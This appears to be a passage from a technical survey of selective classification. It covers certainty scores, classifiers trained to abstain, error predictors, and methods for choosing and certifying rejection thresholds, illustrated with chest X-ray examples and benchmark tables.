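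The four groups of X-rays used earlier to illustrate Chow's rule show what the ratio does. The classifier is right on 88.75% of them.

| Chance that the label is right | Share of all correct predictions | Share of all wrong predictions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 55.8% | 4.4% | 12.5 |
| 0.90 | 25.4% | 22.2% | 1.14 |
| 0.75 | 12.7% | 33.3% | 0.38 |
| 0.55 | 6.2% | 40.0% | 0.15 |

The ratio falls in step with the chance of being right. This holds in general, because Bayes' rule gives

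q / (1 − q) = (p_c / p_w) × π / (1 − π)

where q is the chance that the classifier is right on the input and π is its overall accuracy. In the third row, 0.38 × 0.8875/0.1125 is about 3, and odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 0.75. Since π is the same for every input, the ratio and q always rank inputs identically. The ideal score is therefore Chow's, and the Neyman–Pearson argument adds a new way to estimate it.

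Heng and Soh propose two estimates, both based on running the classifier on labelled training data and separating its correct predictions from its errors. Δ-MDS computes class means and a shared covariance for each group, and subtracts the Mahalanobis score for the wrong group from the one for the correct group. Δ-KNN uses neighbours:

Δ-KNN = log v − log u

Here u is the distance to the kth nearest correctly labelled example, and v is the distance to the kth nearest wrongly labelled one. In practice, Heng and Soh average the logarithms over the k nearest examples, which improved the results slightly.

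With k = 1, an ordinary X-ray that is 0.5 units from the nearest correctly classified training example and 1 unit from the nearest misclassified one has a Δ-KNN of log(1/0.5) = 0.69. An ambiguous X-ray at distances of 0.5 and 0.4 has a Δ-KNN of log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. A plain nearest-neighbour score would rank the ambiguous X-ray first, because its nearest training example is 0.4 units away, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary one. Since log v − log u equals log(v/u), Δ-KNN resembles a Trust Score that contrasts right with wrong predictions instead of one class with another.

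### How far the optimality claim goes

Heng and Soh prove that both scores are optimal under certain assumptions. They offer the proofs to explain the scores and don't require real networks to meet the assumptions. The proof for Δ-MDS assumes that the feature vectors of correct and wrong predictions each follow a Gaussian distribution. The proof for Δ-KNN holds only in the limit of infinitely many examples of both correct and wrong predictions. A network that makes few errors on its training data provides few examples of wrong predictions, and these may not resemble the errors it makes in use.

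Heng and Soh get their best results by adding a multiple of the logit margin to a Δ score. This improvement shows that the separate scores are not optimal in practice. If both were, they would rank every input in the same order, and so would any positively weighted sum of them. Their proof that the sum is optimal requires the densities to be products of those behind the separate scores, which is not guaranteed.

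Heng and Soh define p_c and p_w over all the inputs the classifier meets, shifted or not, but estimate both from training data, which is a further problem under distribution shift. Under pure covariate shift, a fixed classifier's chance of getting a given input right does not change, so if their ratio were known exactly for every input, it would still rank inputs in the same order.

An estimate in feature space has no such protection. Few training examples may lie near the shifted inputs, and the network may give similar feature vectors to quite different images. If a region of feature space contained mostly clear X-rays in training but contains mostly blurred ones in use, the classifier may be wrong much more often there, while the Δ scores stay the same. The lemma describes the best score for the deployment data, and only tests can show whether a score fitted to the training data comes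 close to it.

### Results with CLIP, EVA and smaller networks

Heng and Soh tested the scores on ImageNet and six shifted variants, including sketches, artistic renditions and heavily corrupted photographs. They mixed each shifted set with ordinary ImageNet photographs. One classifier was a version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, which labels an image with the class name that fits it best. CLIP can choose from any list of classes, so they tested it on all seven sets. They tested EVA and ResNet-50, whose 1,000 classes are fixed, only on the four sets that contain every class. The table gives AURC multiplied by 100 and averaged over the sets. Its last column is for a language model that predicts star ratings for shifted Amazon reviews.

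| Score | CLIP, seven sets | CLIP, four sets | EVA, four sets | ResNet-50, four sets | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 8.43 | 11.5 | 5.43 | 16.5 | 13.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 11.3 | 13.9 | 5.60 | 39.9 | 22.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 9.83 | 13.1 | 5.56 | 36.4 | 21.3 |
| Logit margin | 5.67 | 7.39 | 4.11 | 16.2 | 14.1 |
| Δ-MDS | 6.50 | 7.81 | 4.18 | 21.1 | 14.4 |
| Δ-KNN | 5.89 | 7.32 | 4.31 | 25.3 | 14.2 |
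| Δ-MDS plus margin | 5.12 | 6.51 | 3.86 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| Δ-KNN plus margin | 5.01 | 6.43 | 4.00 | 16.0 | 13.8 |

Plain distances were worse than softmax confidence in every column. The Δ scores, which compare correct with wrong predictions, had about 40% lower AURC than plain distances with CLIP over the seven sets, and the reduction was larger in some other CLIP tests. But neither Δ score alone beat the logit margin over the seven sets, and on ResNet-50 both were much worse than softmax confidence. The two combinations had the lowest average AURC in each of the four image columns, but the gain over the margin was clear only for CLIP and EVA. On the sketches alone, however, softmax confidence with ResNet-50 had an AURC of 23.4, lower than either combination.

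The gain on the Amazon reviews was also small. Combining Δ-MDS with softmax confidence gave the best score, 13.6, compared with 13.9 for softmax confidence alone. The evidence for adding feature distances is therefore stronger for large image models than for classifiers in general.

Heng and Soh compare the best results of the two large models, 3.86 for EVA and 5.01 for CLIP, but the CLIP figure includes three datasets on which EVA was not tested. On the four shared datasets, CLIP's best result is 6.43, so EVA's lead is larger than their comparison suggests. Normalised AURC, which largely removes the effect of EVA's higher accuracy, was 0.157 for EVA and 0.187 for CLIP.

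Measuring familiarity helped more when some test images came from new classes. With EVA, the average AURC on mixtures of ImageNet and new classes was 6.60 for the plain Mahalanobis score, 6.80 for the margin and 5.70 for Δ-MDS. With CLIP, however, the Mahalanobis score did much worse than the margin, at 14.0 against 9.73.

Storing feature vectors for the whole training set may be unnecessary. With CLIP on ordinary ImageNet photographs, combining Δ-KNN with the margin gave an AURC of 3.98 using all the labelled examples and 4.17 using 10% of them. Using 0.1%, roughly one image per class, it gave 4.81, almost the same as the margin alone. Δ-MDS needs more data because it estimates a mean for every class. Using 1% of the examples, its combination with the margin gave an AURC of 10.5, far worse than the margin alone.

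Adding a distance to a confidence score is less reliable. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis score to softmax confidence to detect unfamiliar images. This helped some networks detect images of textures, but it had no clear advantage on photographs of plants and animals or on a set of new object classes. If two images have indistinguishable features, no combination of scores computed from those features can separate them.

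### CANARY: distance within the predicted class

Shin and Kim wanted to isolate the part of a feature vector that provides information that softmax confidence does not. Their method, CANARY, uses the training images that the network labelled correctly and does not require retraining the network.

CANARY first removes the 512 directions in which the stored feature vectors vary most, leaving a residual. For ViT-B/16, which has 768 features, the residual has 256 dimensions. The idea is that the removed directions mainly separate the classes, and softmax confidence already uses that information. CANARY then measures the distance from a new input's residual to its 100th nearest neighbour among the stored residuals of the predicted class. A large distance means that the input is unusual for that class.

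The distance and the softmax confidence are on different scales, so CANARY converts each to a rank between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the values for correct predictions on ordinary validation data. Let s_m be the rank of the confidence and s_r the rank of the residual, with higher values better. The final score is

w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r

where w is a weight chosen on the same ordinary data. With w = 0.8, an input with both ranks at 0.5 gets −0.69. Another input with a confidence rank of 0.6 and a residual rank of 0.01 gets −1.33. It would be rejected first despite its higher confidence, because only 1% of correct predictions have a residual so unusual for their class.

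The neighbour search doesn't assume a particular distribution for the residuals. Shin and Kim found that the residuals of a typical class were nearly Gaussian in ViT-B/16 but had many more extreme values in four other networks. No single Gaussian model worked best for all the networks, but the neighbour distance matched or came close to the best result on each.

Removing the main directions had little effect. Varying the share removed from none to 90% changed the AUROC of the combined score by at most 0.0021. Shin and Kim argue that the information in those directions duplicates softmax confidence, so keeping it neither helps nor harms the combination. The evidence therefore supports measuring distance within the predicted class more strongly than it supports using the residual. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often mislabel, distances within the predicted class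 improved on softmax confidence for every network, while distances to the whole training set helped less and made results worse with ViT-B/16.

In the main result, CANARY matched or improved on softmax confidence in 382 of 385 settings by excess AURC, and in 379 by AUROC. The settings are five networks under 77 shifts each. Of those shifts, 75 are artificial (15 types of image corruption at five levels of severity), so only ten settings involve natural shifts. The corrupted sets are altered versions of the same photographs, which makes the count less broad than it sounds. The count also does not measure the size of the gains. The next table gives excess AURC multiplied by 100, averaged over all 77 shifts and for artistic renditions alone. Its last column is for fDBD, a score based on distance to the decision boundary.

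| Network | Weight w | Softmax, all | CANARY, all | Softmax, renditions | CANARY, renditions | fDBD, renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 5.82 | 5.78 | 11.5 | 11.4 | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 8.23 | 8.13 | 12.7 | 12.1 | 10.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 6.14 | 5.69 | 10.9 | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 7.42 | 6.66 | 12.8 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 8.75 | 7.80 | 14.0 | 10.9 | 10.0 |

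The average gain is negligible for ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50. The weight explains both the negligible gains and the rarity of losses, because at w = 0.95 the combined score is mostly softmax confidence. Where CANARY did worse, AUROC fell by at most 0.0002. The boundary score did better than CANARY on the renditions with all five networks, but was usually worse than softmax confidence on corrupted images.

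CANARY helped most where softmax confidence was poor at ranking predictions on ordinary data. Shin and Kim checked this with two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training. The version whose softmax confidence ranked predictions less well gained 0.42 points of AUROC, and the other gained 0.08. A hospital could therefore estimate the likely benefit before deployment. On ObjectNet, a separate set of photographs that they held out for testing, CANARY again matched or improved on softmax confidence with every network.

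Shin and Kim compared CANARY with 19 scores, but not with the logit margin or Cattelan and Silva's normalised score. These two scores also help most when softmax confidence is weak, and they need no stored training data. Better use of the logits may therefore provide some of CANARY's gain.

CANARY also cannot catch an error when the input looks typical of the wrong class. If an unusual case of heart failure produces the same features as a typical case of pneumonia, its residual will be close to those of the stored pneumonia images and its softmax confidence may be high. Shin and Kim suggest that catching such errors will require other signals, such as distance to the decision boundary or information directly from the image.

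## Training a model to abstain

The scores in the preceding sections are computed for classifiers trained to answer every input. A model can also be trained to abstain. A network can learn which of its predictions to accept while it learns to classify, or it can have an extra "abstain" output alongside the classes. A third option is to leave the classifier unchanged and train a separate model to predict its errors.

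### SelectiveNet: a selection head

In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) argue for joint training by analogy with an exam. A student who has to answer questions on only five of ten topics does better to study five well than all ten. Similarly, a network that will pass 30% of X-rays to a doctor doesn't need to use capacity learning to classify them.

SelectiveNet has three output heads on one shared network. The prediction head gives class probabilities. The selection head gives a number g between 0 and 1, where 1 means accept. Training minimises

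selective loss = (Σ gᵢℓᵢ) / (Σ gᵢ) + λ · max(0, c − average g)²

where ℓᵢ is the prediction head's ordinary loss on example i, c is the target coverage and λ is 32. The first term is the average loss on accepted examples. The second is a penalty for accepting too few.

Suppose four X-rays have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. Accepting all of them gives a selective loss of 0.65. Rejecting the last reduces the selective loss to 0.20 and coverage to 75%. With a 75% coverage target, there is no penalty. With a 90% target, the penalty is 32 × 0.15² = 0.72, so the total is 0.92, which is worse than accepting all four. Giving the last X-ray a g of 0.6 would meet the 90% target with a selective loss of 0.50.

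The third head, the auxiliary head, performs the same prediction task but is trained on every example with an ordinary loss. Without it, the network would concentrate on a fraction of the training set before it had learned useful basic features, and could settle on the wrong fraction. The total loss is the average of the selective and auxiliary losses. The auxiliary head is used only during training.

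The penalty alone does not guarantee the target coverage on new data. A network trained for 70% coverage answered on 77% of the CIFAR-10 test images when it accepted every image with g above 0.5. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore reset the threshold on held-out images so that the network accepts the target share. These images need no labels because this step only requires their g values.

Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a separate SelectiveNet network for each target coverage, but their results give little evidence that this is necessary. They took five CIFAR-10 networks, trained for coverages from 70% to 90%, and reset the threshold of each to produce all five coverages. At four of the five coverages, a network trained for a different coverage had the lowest average error. At 80% coverage, for example, the network trained for 90% had an error rate of 0.79% and the one trained for 80% had 0.86%.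 Differences this small may be due to chance. Moving far from the target did increase error, since the network trained for 70% had an error rate of 2.65% at 90% coverage, compared with 2.43% for the network trained for 90%.

### Deep Gamblers: a payoff for the right class

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, treat classification as a horse race. A gambler divides a sum of money among the horses and may keep some in reserve. Money on the winner is multiplied by a payoff o, money on the other horses is lost, and the reserve is returned unchanged. The network has one output per class and one for the reserve, and a softmax makes them sum to 1. The loss for an example with the correct class y is

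−log(p_y + p_abstain / o)

Minimising the loss maximises the rate at which the gambler's money would grow over many races. The payoff must be between 1 and the number of classes, because the best strategy is never to bet if the payoff is lower and never to keep a reserve if it is higher.

Suppose there are two classes, the payoff is 1.5, and the likelier class has a true probability of p. The gambler's best strategy is to reserve 3(1 − p) of the money and bet the rest on that class, or to reserve everything if p is below 2/3. An X-ray with a 97% chance of pneumonia gets an abstain output of 0.09, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.60. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives a rule for such networks that accepts a prediction when the payoff times the largest class output exceeds the abstain output. Here that happens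 when p is above 0.8, which is Chow's threshold for a rejection cost of 0.2. Liu and colleagues instead use validation data to choose a threshold on the abstain output, so one network can be used at any coverage.

In this ideal case the abstain output depends only on p, so it adds no information to accurate class probabilities. Liu and colleagues similarly note that the best rejection score can be calculated from the class probabilities without training, and suggest that the real benefit of their loss is a better internal representation of the data.

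On CIFAR-10, networks trained with a payoff below 6.3 abstained on everything unless they were first trained with the ordinary loss for 100 passes through the data. The best single network used a payoff of 2.2, so it needed this initial training.

### Self-adaptive training: targets from past predictions

Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, also add an abstain output, but tell the network more directly when to use it. Their loss is

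−[t log p_y + (1 − t) log p_abstain]

where t is a running average of the probability that the network has given to the example's label. It starts at 1, which makes the loss an ordinary one. After an initial period, each pass through the data updates it. In the default setting, the new t is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the current probability.

If the network keeps giving an X-ray's label, "pneumonia", a probability of 0.3, t falls to 0.93 after one update and 0.54 after ten. By then nearly half the loss rewards abstaining. For an easy X-ray, whose label keeps getting a high probability, t stays close to 1. The method was originally designed for training data with wrong labels, which also tend to get low probabilities.

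Huang and colleagues compared error rates on CIFAR-10, taking the figures for the other methods from earlier papers. "Softmax" is an ordinary network that rejects inputs when its softmax confidence is low.

| Coverage | Softmax | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.12% | 6.05% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.19% | 1.93% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% | 0.66% | 0.67% |
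| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% | 0.43% | 0.34% |

At 80% coverage, the ordinary network made about 84 errors in 8,000 answers and Deep Gamblers made about 53. But each trained method changes both the classifier and the rule for rejecting its predictions. The two networks with an abstain output also made fewer errors at full coverage, where they reject nothing, so at least part of their advantage comes from better classification.

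### Replacing the learned selector with softmax confidence

In *Towards Better Selective Classification* (ICLR 2023), Feng, Ahmed and colleagues separated the effect of the learned selector from that of the classifier. They trained networks with methods that learn a selector, discarded the selector, and ranked the same networks' predictions by softmax confidence. The predicted labels stayed the same, so any change in selective risk came from the ranking. Softmax confidence did better than the learned selectors at every coverage on every dataset they tried. They concluded that the earlier gains came from training a better classifier, not from the selectors. Adding an entropy term to the training loss improved the results further.

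Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, repeated the comparison. Their error rates on CIFAR-100 show how large the difference can be:

| Coverage | SelectiveNet, own selector | SelectiveNet, softmax | Deep Gamblers, own selector | Deep Gamblers, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22.1% | 22.1% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| 80% | 14.4% | 12.3% | 17.4% | 12.5% |
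| 50% | 10.4% | 4.2% | 13.5% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 1.1% | 9.5% | 1.1% |

SelectiveNet's own selector hardly improved below 50% coverage. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the training signal. A large network can classify nearly all its training examples correctly, so the training loss no longer gives the selection head much information about which kinds of input are hard. A similar shortage of errors affects Heng and Soh's Δ scores.

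The results were less uniform on the other two datasets. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the Deep Gamblers selector was almost useless, with an error rate of 18.9% at 50% coverage against 6.2% for softmax confidence. SelectiveNet's selector was slightly better than softmax confidence at 70% coverage (8.3% against 8.5%) and worse at 50% (5.5% against 4.5%). On Stanford Cars, a dataset of photographs of car models, SelectiveNet's selector and softmax confidence were about equally good. These tables support the claim that the learned selectors are usually no better than softmax confidence. They are weaker evidence that the classifiers are better than ordinary networks, because they include no ordinary network at reduced coverage. At full coverage on ImageNet-100, the error rate was 21.8% for an ordinary network, 21.1% for SelectiveNet and 20.8% for Deep Gamblers.

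Mishra and colleagues tried to repair the selection head instead of discarding it. They added a term to SelectiveNet's loss,

μ (g − s^γ)²

where s is the softmax confidence and μ and γ are constants. This penalises the head for disagreeing with the softmax confidence during training. On ImageNet-100, the repaired head had an error rate of 3.3% at 50% coverage, while softmax confidence had one of 5.6% on the same network and 4.5% on the original SelectiveNet. So a learned selector can beat softmax confidence. But on CIFAR-100, softmax confidence still gave lower error rates at most coverages, and at 10% coverage on ImageNet-100 the original SelectiveNet with softmax confidence did best of all, at 0.2%. Mishra and colleagues did not test the logit margin, and all their test data came from the same sources as the training data.

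Other work also suggests that the gains come from the classifier itself. Wu, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification*, trained networks to give similar feature vectors to images of the same class and different ones to images of different classes. This lowered selective risk on four image datasets at almost every coverage. Rabanser and Papernot found that self-adaptive training ordered predictions on CIFAR-100 slightly better than ordinary training, but not as well as an ensemble. Liang and colleagues found that the logit margin matched or beat SelectiveNet's own score on the same network.

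### Predicting the classifier's errors

An error predictor is a separate model that learns from a finished classifier's record. One runs the classifier on labelled examples kept out of its training and marks each prediction right (r = 1) or wrong (r = 0). The predictor then learns to output the probability q that a prediction is right, for example by minimising

−[r log q + (1 − r) log(1 − q)]

and q becomes the certainty score. Because the examples are new to the classifier, they include the sort of errors it makes in use, which the selection head rarely sees.

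Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested this design on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar data in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. The model answered each question by choosing a span of words from a passage, so the possible answers differed from one input to the next, unlike the fixed labels of an ordinary classifier. Softmax confidence here is the probability of the most likely span.

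They trained the language model BERT on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Their error predictor was a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. It used seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the chosen answer, and the five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 held-out SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one of five foreign datasets, and tuned it on another 400 of each. They tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 from a *different* foreign dataset. The table gives the highest coverage at which accuracy reached a given level, averaged over all 20 pairings of foreign datasets.

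| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Softmax confidence, BERT also trained on the foreign examples | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Error predictor, SQuAD examples only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Error predictor, SQuAD and foreign examples | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ordering | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The foreign examples account for only 2.4 of the 7.8 points of coverage gained at 80% accuracy, and the rest came from having an error predictor at all. These coverage figures depend on a threshold fitted to the test data.

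Foreign examples helped because the same softmax confidence corresponded to different accuracy on familiar and foreign questions. At a confidence of 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only about 45% of the time on foreign data. A single threshold on softmax confidence therefore accepted too many answers to foreign questions. A predictor trained on both kinds of question can learn to lower the score when there are signs that a question is foreign, such as an unusual passage length. Some of these signs carry over to other foreign datasets. Removing passage length from the predictor's inputs reduced coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%.

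Two further results fit this explanation. The predictor had almost no advantage over softmax confidence when the test data were all from SQuAD or all foreign, because there were not two groups to put on a common scale. Foreign examples also helped most when they resembled the test data. Examples from TriviaQA helped with SearchQA, and vice versa (both use web snippets), but no dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

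Rejecting every out-of-domain question would have discarded many correct answers, since BERT answered 40% to 50% of the questions correctly on four of the five datasets and 18% on SearchQA. These figures may be too low, because Kamath and colleagues examined 100 confident "errors" on TriviaQA and found that 62% were acceptable alternative answers or slightly different spans. Class labels are less prone to this ambiguity, so the size of the gain may not carry over to image classifiers.

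Averaging BERT's probabilities over 30 dropout passes also improved the ordering. This gave 57.5% coverage at 80% accuracy without an error predictor or foreign examples, but took 30 times as much computation. An error predictor that also used the dropout results reached 60.0% coverage.

The best use of labelled examples depends on where they come from. Kamath and colleagues found that when the examples came from the test domain, adding them to BERT's training data and rejecting on softmax confidence gave a lower AURC than using them to train an error predictor (16.4 against 17.9, multiplied by 100). A hospital with labelled images from its new scanner might therefore do better to retrain the classifier, if it can, than to train an error predictor.

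A hospital that buys a finished classifier usually cannot train it to abstain. SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training all require the original training data and a new training run, and SelectiveNet also requires a target coverage chosen in advance. An error predictor like the one for BERT needs only the classifier's output probabilities and some labelled examples, but these must include examples from outside the training distribution that resemble the shift the hospital will face. Softmax confidence and the logit margin require no extra training, only labelled data to set a threshold. Rabanser and Papernot's analysis suggests a way to check whether the extra work is worthwhile: if an error predictor identifies mistakes no better than the classifier's own confidence does, there is little ranking error left to correct.

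## Choosing the threshold

A certainty score only ranks predictions, so someone still has to choose the score below which the classifier rejects an input. They can base this threshold on the penalty for a rejection, the share of inputs the classifier has to handle, or the highest error rate its users will accept.

### From a cost or a target to a threshold

If an error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of c, and the score is an accurate probability that the prediction is correct, the threshold is Chow's 1 − c. Logit margins and RelSim values are not probabilities, so for these scores one computes the total loss at each candidate threshold on labelled calibration data and chooses the threshold with the lowest total. In the first example of a risk-coverage curve, ten predictions have errors at ranks 6, 9 and 10. If a rejection has a loss of 0.2, accepting the top five gives a total of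 5 × 0.2 = 1.0, and accepting the top eight gives 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4. If a rejection has a loss of 0.5, the totals are 2.5 and 2.0, so the best threshold is lower and accepts eight.

Choosing a threshold to meet a target coverage requires no labels. A hospital that wants answers on 80% of its X-rays can score 400 recent ones and set the threshold at the score that 80% of them reach. Coverage on later X-rays from the same source will usually be within about four percentage points of the target.

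For a target error rate, one looks for the lowest threshold at which the accepted calibration cases meet the target. A threshold of 0.95 for a 5% error rate rejects too much. Franc and colleagues derive the exact threshold and show that the riskiest accepted input can have a higher chance of error than the target, because the safer inputs lower the average. In the four groups of X-rays used to illustrate Chow's rule, the groups with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90 have a combined error rate of 4%. The hospital can also accept a random quarter of the 0.75 group, where each label has a 25% chance of being wrong, and reach exactly 5% at a coverage of 78.75%. A threshold of 0.95 would have accepted only the first group, for a coverage of 50% and an error rate of 1%.

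A user may not know how to weigh errors against rejections or what performance target to set. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) instead learns a separate threshold for each class by imposing a randomness condition on the rejected predictions.

### One threshold or one per region

A single threshold works well if a given score means the same thing everywhere. Hendrickx and colleagues note that this assumption is strict and can fail when, for example, some classes are more spread out than others.

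Fischer and colleagues' *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* shows the problem with a single threshold on an artificial data set of five round clusters in a row, each its own class. The second cluster is centred at (44, 3) with a standard deviation of 20, and the third at (85, 3) with a standard deviation of 0.5. If each class has one prototype at its centre, a point at (88, 3) gets the label of the third cluster with a RelSim of 0.88, but it is six standard deviations from that centre and most likely belongs to the fourth cluster. A point at (34, 3) gets the label of the second cluster, almost certainly correctly, with a RelSim of only 0.82. Any single threshold that rejects the first point also rejects the second.

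A local reject option gives each prototype its own threshold, which applies to the inputs nearest that prototype. With one prototype per class, this means one threshold per class.

The difficulty is choosing the thresholds together. Within one region, the useful candidates are easy to find. Sort the region's examples by certainty and raise the threshold until it is about to reject a correct prediction. Every error passed on the way costs nothing to reject. Each further step rejects one more correct prediction and any errors just above it. Fischer and colleagues give an example with three regions:

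| Errors caught after rejecting | 0 correct | 1 correct | 2 correct | 3 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Region 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | – |
| Region 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 |

Suppose the system may reject three correct predictions. Rejecting one in each region catches 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 errors. Rejecting all three in region 3 catches 3 + 2 + 20 = 25. Both choices use thresholds that are sensible within their own region, so examining each region separately does not show which choice is better.

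This example has only 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 combinations, but seven regions with 100 candidates each would have 10¹⁴. Fischer and colleagues avoid checking them all with a dynamic programme, which adds one region at a time and reuses earlier results. In simplified form, let B_j(n) be the most errors that the first j regions can catch while rejecting n correct predictions, and let E_j(i) be the number that region j catches while rejecting i. Then

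B_j(n) = max over i of [B_{j−1}(n − i) + E_j(i)]

For the first two regions together, the most errors that can be rejected are 5, 6, 9 and 11 when zero, one, two and three correct predictions are rejected, respectively. With the third region added, the maximum for three correct predictions rejected is the largest of 11 + 1, 9 + 2, 6 + 10 and 5 + 20, which is 25. The result is always optimal for the data used. Running time grows roughly with the square of the number of examples, and memory use grows linearly.

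Their faster alternative is a greedy method that repeatedly raises the threshold with the largest immediate gain. At each step, it also checks whether putting all the rejections so far into a single region would be better, and it looks further ahead if there is a tie. In the example, the first rejection catches one extra error in any region, so the method looks one step further. Two rejections in region 3 catch nine extra errors, and the next step reaches the optimal 25. The running time grows linearly with the number of examples, and memory use depends only on the number of prototypes. On the training data, the method's accuracy-reject curves were almost the same as the optimal ones. The dynamic programme did better only in small ranges on two data sets, mainly where the system rejected most of the inputs.

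In her dissertation, Fischer treats the choice of thresholds as a multiple-choice knapsack problem, in which one picks exactly one threshold for each region without rejecting more than a set number of correct predictions. She also applies local rejection to decision trees and support vector machines.

### Where local thresholds helped

Fischer and colleagues compared global and local thresholds for three LVQ models with one prototype per class. They chose the local thresholds on training data with the greedy method and measured accuracy on held-out data. RSLVQ rejected by its own probability, and GMLVQ rejected by RelSim. Localized GMLVQ also used RelSim but learned a separate distance measure for each prototype, which makes it the most flexible of the three.

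On the five clusters, local thresholds greatly improved RSLVQ and GMLVQ, but neither model matched the curve of Chow's rule with the true probabilities. Localized GMLVQ matched it with either global or local thresholds. Its separate distance measures had already put the scores from different regions on a common scale, so it didn't need local thresholds. On two overlapping clusters with noise, global and local thresholds gave almost identical results for all three models.

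The real data showed a similar pattern. They included four of the sets from the 2014 comparison of LVQ scores:

- On the meat spectra (the Tecator set), GMLVQ's accuracy rose from about 92% to 94% when it rejected 10% of the samples, and local thresholds were slightly better than a global one in that range.
- On the outdoor photographs (image segmentation), local thresholds clearly helped RSLVQ and GMLVQ. Localized GMLVQ was 95% accurate without rejection and gained three points by rejecting 10%.
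- On the rotated objects (Coil), GMLVQ reached 100% accuracy by rejecting less than 10% of the images, and localized GMLVQ by rejecting less than 2%. RSLVQ did worse, and local thresholds clearly improved it.

One experiment used data from 147 patients with adrenal tumours, 102 benign and 45 malignant. Over 1,000 random splits into training and test data, global and local thresholds for GMLVQ gave nearly equal accuracy until the model had rejected about 10% of the patients. Beyond that, local thresholds gave higher accuracy.

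Support vector machines with Platt's probabilities were the baseline for the LVQ models. They were more accurate than the LVQ models on the outdoor photographs, at 97% without rejection, and slightly more accurate on the rotated objects. On the meat spectra, RSLVQ and localized GMLVQ were comparable to them. On the breast cancer surgery data, all the LVQ models matched them up to 25% rejection, and the two models using RelSim did better at higher rejection rates. GMLVQ with local thresholds also matched the support vector machine on the tumour data, using two prototypes, while the support vector machine stored data from an average of 31 patients.

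Local thresholds are therefore mostly useful when the score's scale varies from region to region. Hendrickx and colleagues mention calibrating the score instead, so that one global threshold is enough. Local thresholds also divide the data, so each one is set from fewer examples. With only 147 patients, the threshold for each class depends on a handful of errors, and choosing thresholds for a model with many prototypes would require far more examples.

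### Certifying an error rate

A threshold that meets a 1% error target on the calibration set may still miss it in use, because the calibration set is only a sample. Certification chooses the threshold using an upper bound on the true error rate instead of the observed rate. The bound assumes that the calibration cases and later cases come from the same distribution, so it is not guaranteed to hold after a shift.

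Suppose the hospital has fixed its threshold in advance, and the threshold accepts m calibration X-rays, of which e have the wrong label. If the true error rate among accepted X-rays is b, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. The upper bound is the value of b at which e or fewer errors would have a probability of only δ:

Σ (from k = 0 to e) C(m, k) bᵏ (1 − b)^(m−k) = δ

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from m. The solution is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. It falls below the true error rate in at most a fraction δ of repeated calibration samples.

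With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ᵐ = δ. For 300 accepted X-rays and 95% confidence, b = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. Three errors among the 300 would raise the bound to 2.6%, although the observed error rate would be 1%. Rejected X-rays don't count towards m, so at a coverage of 60% the hospital would have to label 500 X-rays to obtain 300 accepted ones.

These figures apply to a single preset threshold. A hospital that tests 20 thresholds and keeps the lowest one that passes has 20 chances to be misled by a lucky sample. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds, which keeps the chance that any bound fails below the original δ. With 20 thresholds, 300 accepted X-rays without an error give a bound of 2.0% instead of 1.0%. To certify 1%, the hospital needs 597 error-free cases instead of 299.

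The guarantee does not hold without the correction. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) scans many thresholds with uncorrected bounds, so it claims no finite-sample guarantee. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) presents two valid procedures. One applies the Bonferroni correction to a grid of thresholds fixed before anyone looks at the calibration labels. The other chooses a threshold on one labelled set and tests it on another, which needs no correction because only one threshold is tested.

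The same reasoning applies to local thresholds. If the threshold for each region is fixed in advance, a single bound can cover the overall error rate. Testing all 48 combinations in the three-region example would require dividing δ by 48. Certifying an error rate of 1% within each region would require at least 299 accepted cases in each.

### The ImageNet guarantee

Geifman and El-Yaniv used a binary search to reduce the number of thresholds tested. Their algorithm sorts the calibration cases by score and computes the bound at the middle one. If the bound is below the target, the algorithm moves to a lower threshold to accept more cases, and otherwise it moves to a higher one. With 25,000 cases, it needs 15 steps, so it divides δ by 15. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the algorithm to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

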